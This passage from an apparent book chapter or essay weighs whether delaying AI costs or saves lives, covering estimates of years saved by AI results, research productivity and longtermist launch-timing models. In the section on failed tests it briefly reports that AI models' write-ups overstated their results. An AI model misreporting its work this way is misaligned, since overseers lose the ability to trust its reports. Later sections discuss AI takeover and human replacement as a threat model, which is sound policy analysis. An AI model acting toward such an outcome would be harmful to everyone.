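People often know much of what would help with climate change or poverty but fail to do it, whereas curing a disease at least requires somebody to discover the cure. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter in the forthcoming book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, examines the hope that superintelligence would solve such problems. Some enthusiasts want to speed up AI despite its heavy energy use because they expect it to repair the climate later. The chapter argues that they seldom explain how greater scientific or social skill would do this, and that there is too little reason to take substantial risks in the hope that it will.

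A small example shows why skill might not be enough. Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and each can cut its emissions at a cost of $10 billion. Each cut prevents $50 billion of damage, spread evenly over all 100. A country that cuts alone pays $10 billion and saves itself only $500 million, so it does better to leave the cutting to others. If all 100 cut, each pays $10 billion and avoids $50 billion of damage, so all are better off. But a more intelligent government would still lose by cutting alone.

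AI could still help by designing cheaper clean energy. If a cut cost less than half a billion dollars, each country would make it in its own interest, without a treaty. AI might also make cheating easier to detect, which would give governments more reason to trust one another's promises. Greater intelligence clearly helps with inventions such as clean energy, but better detection only helps if governments want an agreement.

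The chapter's doubts about what AI can do have held up less well. It argues that fluency with language is no good reason to expect scientific creativity, and that systems which excel at particular tasks may never match people more generally, but AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. The chapter also discusses a maximally intelligent machine, which might need so much computing time that its answer on the climate would come too late, but Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on such a machine. Still, success in mathematics is not evidence that AI could get 100 governments to agree, and nobody has tested it on anything like that.

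Amodei is less confident here than he is about medicine. He doubts that AI could plan an economy, and he thinks any plan for poor countries has to account for corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust treatments that work. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Even if African incomes grew by 10% a year, they would take 38 years to reach today's American level.

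He is still hopeful, because countries have gone from poor to rich before and smart decisions helped. But he sees no similar reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because both sides in a conflict can use it and it may well help a dictator with propaganda and surveillance.

### Waiting for people to use it

Even a finished invention does little good until people adopt it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it calls normal technologies even though they transformed society. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, partly because owners had to rearrange their buildings and machines around it, and a better motor wouldn't have helped much until they did.

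Medicine may adopt improvements more easily than most fields. Amodei observes that drugs are slow to develop, but doctors and patients generally use them once they exist. That isn't true of everything AI might improve. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Governments, which Amodei compares to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, can be slower still.

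Kapoor and his colleagues complain that both sides stop their analysis too soon. One side assumes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They cite Amodei's compressed century as an example, which is a little unfair because his essay discusses obstacles at length. The other side treats the slowness of clinical trials as settling the question. Kapoor and his colleagues would rather ask what makes trials slow, whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators might work differently.

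Governments could begin reforming drug trials without AGI, and patients would benefit whether people or AI discovered the next drug. In the invented example of a cancer that kills 500,000 people a year, cutting four years from testing would bring the cure four years sooner and save 2 million lives. Even with that reform, delaying AI by five years would lead to 2.5 million more deaths than not delaying it, because the reform would also bring forward the AI's cure. But a society that reformed its trials and delayed AI would lose only half a million more lives than one that did neither. A supporter of speed would want both the reform and fast AI, and so would have to justify the hurry by the 2.5 million deaths it would prevent.

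## How much sooner does AI get results than people would?

The number of deaths from delaying AI depends partly on how much sooner AI would find a cure than people would without it. Nobody can measure that gap for cancer yet, because nobody has a cure. But AI has recently produced results in mathematics, cryptography and software that people were also working towards, and these give some idea of how large such gaps are.

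A rough estimate of how much sooner AI would get results is often good enough. For a five-year pause, it matters a lot whether AI would get them one year sooner or five, but not whether it would get them 20 years sooner or 200.

### Why nobody sees the human date

Once AI has solved a problem, people have less reason to look for their own solution, so we may never learn when they would have found it. The age of the problem can be much greater than the time AI saved. Fermat's Last Theorem had been open for about 350 years in 1990, but an AI that proved it that year would have saved only five years, because Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995.

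Forecasts aren't much more reliable. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of seven "Millennium problems" that each carry a $1 million prize. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Both forecasts allowed for AI's help. A forecast of how long people would take without it could be just as wrong, and nobody will be able to check it.

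Companies also announce successes more often than failures. Suppose a company tries its AI on 100 problems, brings five solutions forward by 20 years each and gets nowhere with the other 95. If it announces only the five, the average gain looks like 20 years, but the average across all 100 is one year. The cost also looks too low, because it leaves out what the company spent on the other 95. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying the company had tried other major problems without success.

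Some failures do become public. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and none worked. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. Anthropic reported the failure because Claude had improved a related result along the way. Three months later a newer effort succeeded, so some of the 95 failures in the example might also turn into successes within months.

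People usually contribute to these results too. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed two other major results that mathematicians had obtained "with heavy AI assistance" or "heavy AI usage". It's hard to divide the credit for such work, but how much we lose by delay doesn't depend on who deserves it. If the same mathematicians would have needed ten more years without AI, AI saved ten years, however much they contributed. Their contribution matters more for judging whether AI could do as well in a field with few experts to guide it.

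### Five results and their human records

The last column of this table is an estimate, and in most rows a loose one.

| Result | Human record | AI's time, cost or score | Years gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Open since 1859, with a 940-page human draft now under review | About six weeks, with a mathematician guiding it | At most about one if the draft is right, otherwise perhaps decades |
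| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | Two years of expert review | 60 hours and about $100,000 | Perhaps less than one |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | A project begun in 2024 that was likely to take several years | 11 days | Several |
| Security proofs for 123 software libraries | 20 person-years for one operating system kernel, seL4 | 180 million lines of proof | Possibly many, because few people would have paid for the work |
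| Diagnosis of very hard simulated cases | Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time | Right 83% of the time | No clear conversion into years |

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it on 20 November 2026. He had suggested the general approach, and Claude did much of the technical work. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

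Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI". Masullo was to spend a year at Stanford polishing it before making it public. If the proof is correct, AI brought a published proof forward by about a year, and people may have had the essential argument first.

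But the draft may be wrong. Eight hours after posting it, Vakil said that readers had reported several errors, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026). Errors in a draft this long can be easy to repair, or they can invalidate the proof. A mathematician who blogs as Persiflage is sceptical of the draft, but admits to having no first-hand knowledge of Masullo and says the scepticism may be mistaken (Persiflage, 2026, *Initial Thoughts on RH*). If the draft fails, people could take decades to find a proof without AI. A five-year pause in AI would then have delayed the proof by the full five years, instead of by about one.

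People also don't understand the proof as soon as it is found, and some mathematicians care more about understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. The version from 22 November reduces the result to 13 statements but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. For somebody who wants an explanation, AI has saved less time than the table suggests.

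HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to verify who sent a message. Its designers hoped it would become a US standard that could withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version by a factor of roughly 67 million, from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger versions remain impractical to break. The researcher who worked with Claude wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice about managing the project.

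Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) suggests that human experts were close behind AI. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers "came very close", and his colleague Daan van Gent thinks that only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week, though they may have known that an attack existed, which makes it much easier to keep looking. Still, it is hard to believe that people would have needed another ten years.

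*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, observes that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Its author also thinks too few people have ever studied the hard problems this kind of cryptography depends on. So part of what AI supplied was attention to those problems. A society could also supply it by training some of its unused talent, but much more slowly than Anthropic did for $100,000.

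The sixty-hour figure is also unusually complete, because anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. Anthropic's other result that month was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used method of encryption. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Counting only the week would make the AI look about five times as fast as it was.

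Translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form is the best case for an estimate, because people had already started the job and had a schedule. Wiles had proved the theorem in ordinary mathematical prose. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to put a proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. Mathematicians expected this to take several years, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished the job in 11 days, working largely on its own.

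The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* explains that Buzzard's job includes more than checking the proof. He still has to add basic number theory to Lean's shared library and write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will do the second. The article also notes that Claude was checking known mathematics, which is easier than discovering something new. AI saved several years on the checking, but we can't assume that it would save as many on an unsolved problem.

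Claude's proofs about 123 libraries aren't comparable to the proof of the seL4 kernel, which took 20 person-years, so people wouldn't necessarily have needed 123 times as long (2,460 person-years) to write them. seL4's developers proved that their kernel, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Claude proved much narrower things, such as that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says such work used to require years of expert effort. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The effort people need also varies a lot between projects. CompCert, a verified program for translating code, took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked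 Proofs* (2026).

Most of these libraries would probably have gone without proofs for a long time because the work was too expensive. The gap may therefore be very long, but partly because few people were working on the proofs. Pancreatic cancer is more like HAWK, since many capable people are already working on it.

The diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, measured accuracy. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes how the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

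If the scores on the hard cases carried over to real patients, 47 more people in every 100 would get the right diagnosis. That could help patients now, without any new discovery. But a generalist who is stuck can refer a real patient to a specialist, and the study doesn't show how much sooner the AI would have made the diagnosis than the specialist. An earlier diagnosis also wouldn't help everyone, since some diseases have no good treatment.

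### Specialised tools and general systems

Specialised AI belongs on the human side of this comparison, so any years it saves leave fewer for AGI to save.

Hurricane forecasting gives a rough estimate of how much time AI saves. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's specialised model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that weather forecasts had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. If hurricane forecasts improve at a similar rate, the model gained about ten years. This estimate is crude because storms differ from ordinary weather and other methods were improving too. But *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that early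 in the 2026 season the model also predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the official forecasts at five days.

In November 2026, OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a job that biologists usually give to specialised software. OpenAI's report, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), describes laboratory tests that found evidence of binding to all five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

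Specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test, so this result is weaker evidence for general AI than it looks. To learn what GPT-6 added, somebody would have to give the same five targets to biologists who had only the specialised models. If they did as well in the same time, the general system would have saved labour but not time. It might still be very useful to a laboratory with no expert in protein design.

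So far, the evidence of years saved is clearer for the specialised forecasting model. This supports the critics who want tools without AGI, but only for problems like weather, where researchers have decades of measurements and learn within days whether a forecast was right. A specialised tool can't choose the next problem or run a whole research project, and Barnett's case for general agents depends on that kind of work.

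### Tests that AI failed

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two AI models to come up with a method for training AI models as good as one that people had recently invented. Neither model had seen that method. As an outside tester, Epoch AI has less reason than an AI company to report only successes.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and that both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

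People were ahead of AI on this problem, so the number of years gained was negative. One method is a small sample, and newer models may soon close the gap, as Claude did with the Riemann hypothesis. But the result is a good reason not to average the five cases in the table and apply that average to all of science.

In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

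These weaknesses matter less where a computer can check the answer. A model that has 649 bad ideas and one good one can still prove a theorem, because Lean quickly rejects the bad ones. Cancer research has no such quick check, and each bad idea may take months to test in the laboratory. AI will therefore probably save fewer years in medicine than it has in mathematics, at least until it gets better at judging its own ideas.

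### People need more and more researchers

All these estimates assume that people without AI would keep making progress at roughly their old pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, suggests that keeping up that pace would take more and more effort. Jones also developed the model of growth and extinction risk described earlier.

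The paper defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. It estimates the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but by 2014 it needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years.

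Suppose each doubling takes about 15% more researcher-years than the one before, which fits the figures for chips. The table shows how long the next ten doublings would take people working without AI.

| Number of researchers | Time for ten more doublings |
| --- | --- |
| Grows by 6.8% a year, as in the past | 20 years |
| Stays the same | 42 years |
| Rises tenfold at once, then stays the same | 4 years |

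Researchers still make progress when their numbers stop growing, but the same progress takes more than twice as long. Once the world's population starts to shrink, the number of researchers can't keep growing at the old rate for long, even if societies find much of their unused talent. This is the best general evidence for the premise that people alone would take much longer. Assuming that a cure for cancer will arrive in 2050 because research has kept a steady pace so far may be too optimistic.

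But harder ideas are harder for AI too. With ten times as many researchers, the chip industry would manage about 15 doublings in a decade. Those doublings would have taken 30 years at its historical pace, with a growing workforce. Amodei hopes for up to a century of progress in a decade, and the full century would take about 1,300 times today's effort. Millions of AI copies might do that much thinking, but they would not supply a matching increase in laboratories or clinical trials.

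Biology may not get harder at the same rate as chip design, and a different rate would change these numbers a lot. The measure is also debatable, because Bloom and his co-authors count each doubling as the same amount of progress, although the latest one added billions of transistors to a chip and an early one added a few thousand. If we counted transistors, researchers today would look far more productive than those in 1971. Neither count is quite right for a cure, because what matters is how much work remains before the first successful drug, and nobody knows that for pancreatic cancer.

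### What the same money could buy

If people need ever more researchers, the money now going into AI might pay for some of them. At the start of 2026, Alphabet told investors it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects that year. Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, which brings the total to about $500 billion. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but these are only three of the companies investing in AI.

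The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes the National Cancer Institute, says its budget is nearly $48 billion a year. The three companies therefore planned to spend more in one year than the NIH spends in ten.

The NIH awards about four-fifths of its budget to outside institutions, where it supports more than 300,000 researchers. That is about $130,000 per researcher per year, although many of them also have other funding. At this rate, $500 billion would support almost four million researchers, far more than anyone could find and train quickly. Most of the money would go unspent or push up wages and equipment prices at existing laboratories.

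A smaller transfer is easier to imagine. One per cent of the companies' spending, or $5 billion a year, would support about 38,000 more researchers, an increase of almost 13%. If a cure in 2050 would need 24 more years of research at today's level, and all of this work could go 13% faster, people would find the cure in about 2047. That estimate is generous, because more researchers wouldn't necessarily make trials faster. But three years is as much as the lost-Einsteins campaign achieved in the earlier example, and the money could start helping sooner, since some trained scientists already lack research posts.

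Getting the money to researchers would be harder, since investors who gave up on data centres would have little reason to fund a cancer laboratory that would never repay them. Public research budgets also rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. The White House proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40% for 2026, and Congress refused, while AI companies' spending kept growing.

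A government could tax AI companies and give the proceeds to the NIH, but it would collect more if they kept building AI and making money. Slowing AI would free some engineers and computing equipment for medical research, but only what laboratories could afford to hire or rent. Critics who count the whole $500 billion as a loss to medicine are therefore overstating the opportunity cost, even if a small part of that money would do medicine a lot of good.

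## What a delay costs when future generations count

If AI killed everyone, the loss would include the eight billion people now alive and everyone who might have lived after them. Those later people don't count on the person-affecting view, but they do on the impersonal view, which holds that a future full of good lives is better than an empty one.

Leaving future people out is less callous than it sounds, because the timing of AGI affects who they will be. If AGI arrived in 2045 instead of 2035, different couples would meet and different children would be conceived, so after a few generations the world would contain a different set of people. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that such choices therefore hardly ever make a particular future person better or worse off. Someone who thinks morality is about helping and harming particular people can conclude that we have no general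 moral reason to make sure there are people in 2200. A supporter of the impersonal view replies that an empty world in 2200 would still be a terrible waste, even though it would contain nobody who was worse off.

Counting future people changes the calculation even if humanity never leaves Earth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people are born each year for the next 10,000 years, or a trillion in all. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point then saves ten billion future lives in expectation, as well as 80 million present ones. A ten-year delay loses at most about 620 million lives. Barnett would refuse a delay that long in exchange for a one-point cut in risk, but somebody who holds the impersonal view should accept it, unless they think a death is more than about 18 times as bad as a life that never begins.

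### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom's numbers are far larger because he assumes that an advanced civilisation would settle other stars. He considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10¹³ stars in total. He estimates that computers around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second.

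Readers who doubt that a computer could have a life worth living can use his more cautious estimate. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom nonetheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades. If the settled future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while a rise of one percentage point in the risk of extinction loses a hundredth of it in expectation. That rise is therefore as bad as ten million years of delay, and Bostrom puts the figure at over ten million. The number of lives lost per second of delay doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both losses.

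By this reckoning, the gain in safety for which Barnett would refuse a ten-year delay is worth a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay, but writers now usually use it for the loss if humanity never expands at all, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The argument fails if future lives count for less simply because they are in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, postponing a steady stream of benefits by one year loses about 3% of its value, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about four months instead of ten million years. But a 3% rate is hard to defend morally, because it makes one death today worse than eight billion deaths in the year 2800. A person may reasonably care less about their own old age than about next year, but that doesn't entitle them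 to discount other people's lives.

Häggström finds the focus on people alive today in Bostrom's 2026 paper very uncharacteristic of him. But Bostrom had already sketched the same position in 2003, when he wrote that someone who counts only existing people should care about speed as well as safety, since those people have to live long enough to benefit.

### When progress brings the end closer

Bostrom's estimate of the loss from delay assumes that civilisation ends at a fixed time, so starting earlier gives it more years. The philosopher Toby Ord questions that assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything a year ahead, including science, the economy and moral norms. If life keeps improving, every later year will be better than it would have been. But the burst might also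 bring forward humanity's eventual end.

Suppose humanity has five decades left, and life is worth 10 units in the first decade, 20 in the second, and so on. These numbers are invented.

| | Decade 1 | Decade 2 | Decade 3 | Decade 4 | Decade 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No burst of progress | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| Ten years ahead, same end date | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
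| Ten years ahead, end comes ten years sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 140 |

If the end date stays fixed, people skip a decade worth 10 and gain one worth 60. If the end moves too, they skip the same decade and gain nothing. Ord compares this to an album on which each song is better than the last. A listener who skips an early track reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

Faster invention wouldn't change when an asteroid struck or the sun died, but it might bring nuclear war or the exhaustion of some vital resource sooner. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. In the invented example, faster progress is a good bet unless the chance that it brings the end forward is above five in six, because the extra decade is so much better than the one people skip.

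An AI that killed everyone soon after its launch would be a clear case in which the date of humanity's end moves with the launch date. Launching ten years earlier would take ten years from humanity's future if the launch was bound to go wrong whenever it happened, and would give humanity ten better years if it was bound to go right. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the value of the future as the area under a curve. A ten-year head start adds a thin strip to that area, while extinction removes nearly all of the area after the launch.

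Building AI quickly also speeds up some things more than others. If AI's abilities arrive ten years sooner but the research on controlling them arrives only three years sooner, launching AI becomes more dangerous. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, recommends slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. His best guess was that AI should arrive somewhat later than it otherwise would, and that research on controlling AI and on enhancing human intelligence biologically should go faster. If that guess is right, the order in which AI and cleverer people arrive matters more than how soon either arrives.

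### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Speed can also make humanity safer. Suppose people face a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until they develop technology that ends the danger. The total risk is 9.5% if that takes 100 years and 4.9% if it takes 50. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that faster progress can lower the total risk this way even if it raises the yearly risk for a while. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain and slowing down only postpones it.

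This argument works best for dangers that persist, such as a stock of nuclear weapons. When the danger comes from the act of invention, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. If a new technology poses a risk only once, at launch, launching it sooner doesn't by itself change the odds. They also give an example in which technology accelerates, protective measures improve only at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. A race to build AI before anybody knows how to control it looks more like that example than like balanced progress.

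### Waiting 39 years instead of nine

Launching a superintelligence might kill everyone, but until one is launched, people remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats that a well-aligned superintelligence could help prevent. In 2021 Binder published a simple model of AGI deployment risk that weighs one danger against the other, and Bostrom summarises it in his 2026 paper.

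In the model, a launch leads either to humanity dying out or to it becoming permanently safe and achieving its full potential. The aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, so nothing that happens to individual people before the launch counts. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research reduces AI risk faster than the other dangers accumulate.

If safety research cuts the AI risk at a steady yearly rate *k*, the earlier rule for individuals, *p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*), still gives the AI risk at which to launch. But *m* is now the yearly chance that something else wipes out humanity, instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. With *m* at 0.1% and the AI risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk reaches 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about 39 years, compared with nine years for individuals.

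The table shows what each choice gives up. The last column uses Bostrom's individual death rate of 2.5% a year.

| Wait | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Chance that humanity comes through | Chance that an average person now alive lives to see a successful launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 20% | 79% | 64% |
| 20 years | 7% | 91% | 57% |
| 39 years | 1% | 95% | 37% |
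| 100 years | Under 0.01% | 90% | 8% |

Waiting 39 years instead of nine raises humanity's chances by 16 percentage points, but most people now alive would die before the launch. Even the impersonal view doesn't favour waiting a century in this case, because by then there is almost no AI risk left to reduce, while the other dangers have kept accumulating.

The best wait depends on the background risk, which nobody knows well. If that risk is 1% a year, the best wait is 17 years, and if it is 0.01%, 62 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. If those were the only other danger, the best wait would be at least 107 years. So on the impersonal view, the main reason to hurry is that people might destroy themselves in some other way first.

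The two views differ even more when safety research is slow. If the AI risk fell by only 2% a year, an average person who cared only about their own lifespan should want to launch at once, accepting a 50% risk of extinction, while someone who cared only about humanity's survival should want to wait 118 years. Both results assume that the risk keeps falling at a steady rate throughout the wait.

The model also shows how a selfish government could launch too early. If it saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, it would launch once the AI risk had fallen to 9%. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 15% risk, and the developer plans to keep working until the risk reaches 1%. If the developer publishes a safety technique that lets the government build a system with an 8% risk, the government may launch first, and the better safety research would have made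 extinction more likely.

People who aren't sure which moral view is right can compromise between rows instead of choosing one. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates strike a deal. A 20-year wait would be an obvious candidate, since it leaves humanity's chance only four points below its best and the individual's seven points below.

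### If people never build it

A permanent ban is a poor choice on the impersonal view. In Binder's model, a constant background risk eventually kills everyone, so even a dangerous launch is better than waiting forever. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a forum post, describes a future in which humanity lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as today, until an asteroid or a supervolcano wipes it out. Its guess is that this future would achieve a billionth of what was possible, so the loss would be almost as great as if humanity had died out immediately.

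That comparison assumes people need AI to reach the stars. If human intelligence could do the same work, even extremely slowly, the delay would matter little on the impersonal view. Getting there 10,000 years later would lose only 0.001% of a billion-year future. But humanity would have to survive that long, and at a background risk of 0.1% a year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. Critics who would leave the work to people therefore have to assume that people will also make the world much safer fairly soon.

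A long pause might also turn into a ban. If a planned 39-year pause had a one-in-five chance of never ending, humanity's chance of a good outcome would drop from 95% to 76%, slightly lower than after a nine-year pause that was sure to end.

### If AI took humanity's place

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett denies that an AI catastrophe would end everything worthwhile, as the argument so far assumes. A large enough asteroid would leave a barren planet, he argues, but AI systems that had killed everyone would presumably carry on, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle other stars. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for eight billion people, but AIs might still live the 10²³ later lives. If so, the distant future no longer affects the comparison, which is then between the people AI might kill and the people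 it might save.

Some AI catastrophes would leave no successors. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that somebody might use AI to create a disease that killed everyone while AI systems still needed people to run the power stations.

Barnett also says that Bostrom's argument, strictly interpreted, no longer applies if AIs survive. But Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers anything that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2014 he explicitly included a civilisation that reached the resources of space and then failed to use them for anything beneficial. So for the argument to stop applying, the surviving AIs would also need to have lives that were worth something.

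Future AIs might not be conscious. Bostrom described such a future as "a Disneyland without children", full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains should produce anything of moral value. He may be right, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. Another reader accepted that AIs might well be conscious but thought their minds could be far stranger than Barnett assumes. For instance, they might have brief flashes of experience that end with each task, or suffer most of the time.

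Conscious successors could still want things of little value. An AI civilisation might be as good as ours, or better, if its members were curious and fond of one another, but it might be worth almost nothing if it filled the galaxy with whatever its training had happened to reward, however skilfully it did so.

The replacement argument works only if the AI and human futures are almost exactly equal in value, as a reader called Denkenberger pointed out. If the AI civilisation would be 90% as good as the human one, replacement would lose a tenth of the value of a billion-year future, and cutting the chance of replacement by one percentage point would justify a delay of a million years. Someone who thinks the AI civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or as good as ours should accept a delay of five million years for the same reduction. If the AI civilisation would be better than ours,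 the impersonal view could even favour replacement, which many people would take as a reason to doubt that view.

Barnett replied that people will probably lose control of the future eventually, so preventing a takeover now might extend human rule only briefly on an astronomical timescale. This is a good answer for anyone who is certain that people will lose control. But suppose their successors would be worthless and there is a 1% chance that people who avoid a takeover now will keep control for good. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would then still be worth 100,000 years of delay. Denkenberger claimed that the stakes remain astronomical even if that chance is one in a billion. The number of lives at stake would still be astronomical, but so would the number lost to delay, and the same cut in risk would be worth less than four days of delay.

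Barnett objects more broadly that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Experts struggle to predict what a housing law will do in twenty years. Bostrom conceded much of this in 2014, when he imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a useful mailing list. The list makes the department slightly more efficient, which might bring AI sooner and so make the world worse.

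The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than most, because an extinct species stays extinct. The case for some delay also doesn't depend on a billion-year forecast. At 100 million births a year, the next thousand years alone would bring 100 billion people. If no AI successors would take their place, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a billion of them in expectation. That outweighs the 620 million deaths during a ten-year delay for anyone who thinks a life that never begins is at least about 60 percent as bad as a death, provided that the delay would cut the risk by that much.

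## What waiting buys, and whether a pause would end

If the risk of extinction from AI is high, a year's delay can save lives overall even if safety researchers make little progress in that time. About 0.8% of people die each year, so even if AI would have prevented every death, the delay saves more lives than it loses when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is 75%, researchers have to remove about a hundredth of it during the year. If it is 10%, they have to remove about a thirteenth, and if it is 1%, about four-fifths.

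Some supporters of building AI quickly doubt that a delay would achieve even this, because they think alignment research can't advance without more capable AI to study. Others fear that a pause would never end.

### Whether alignment research needs the newest systems

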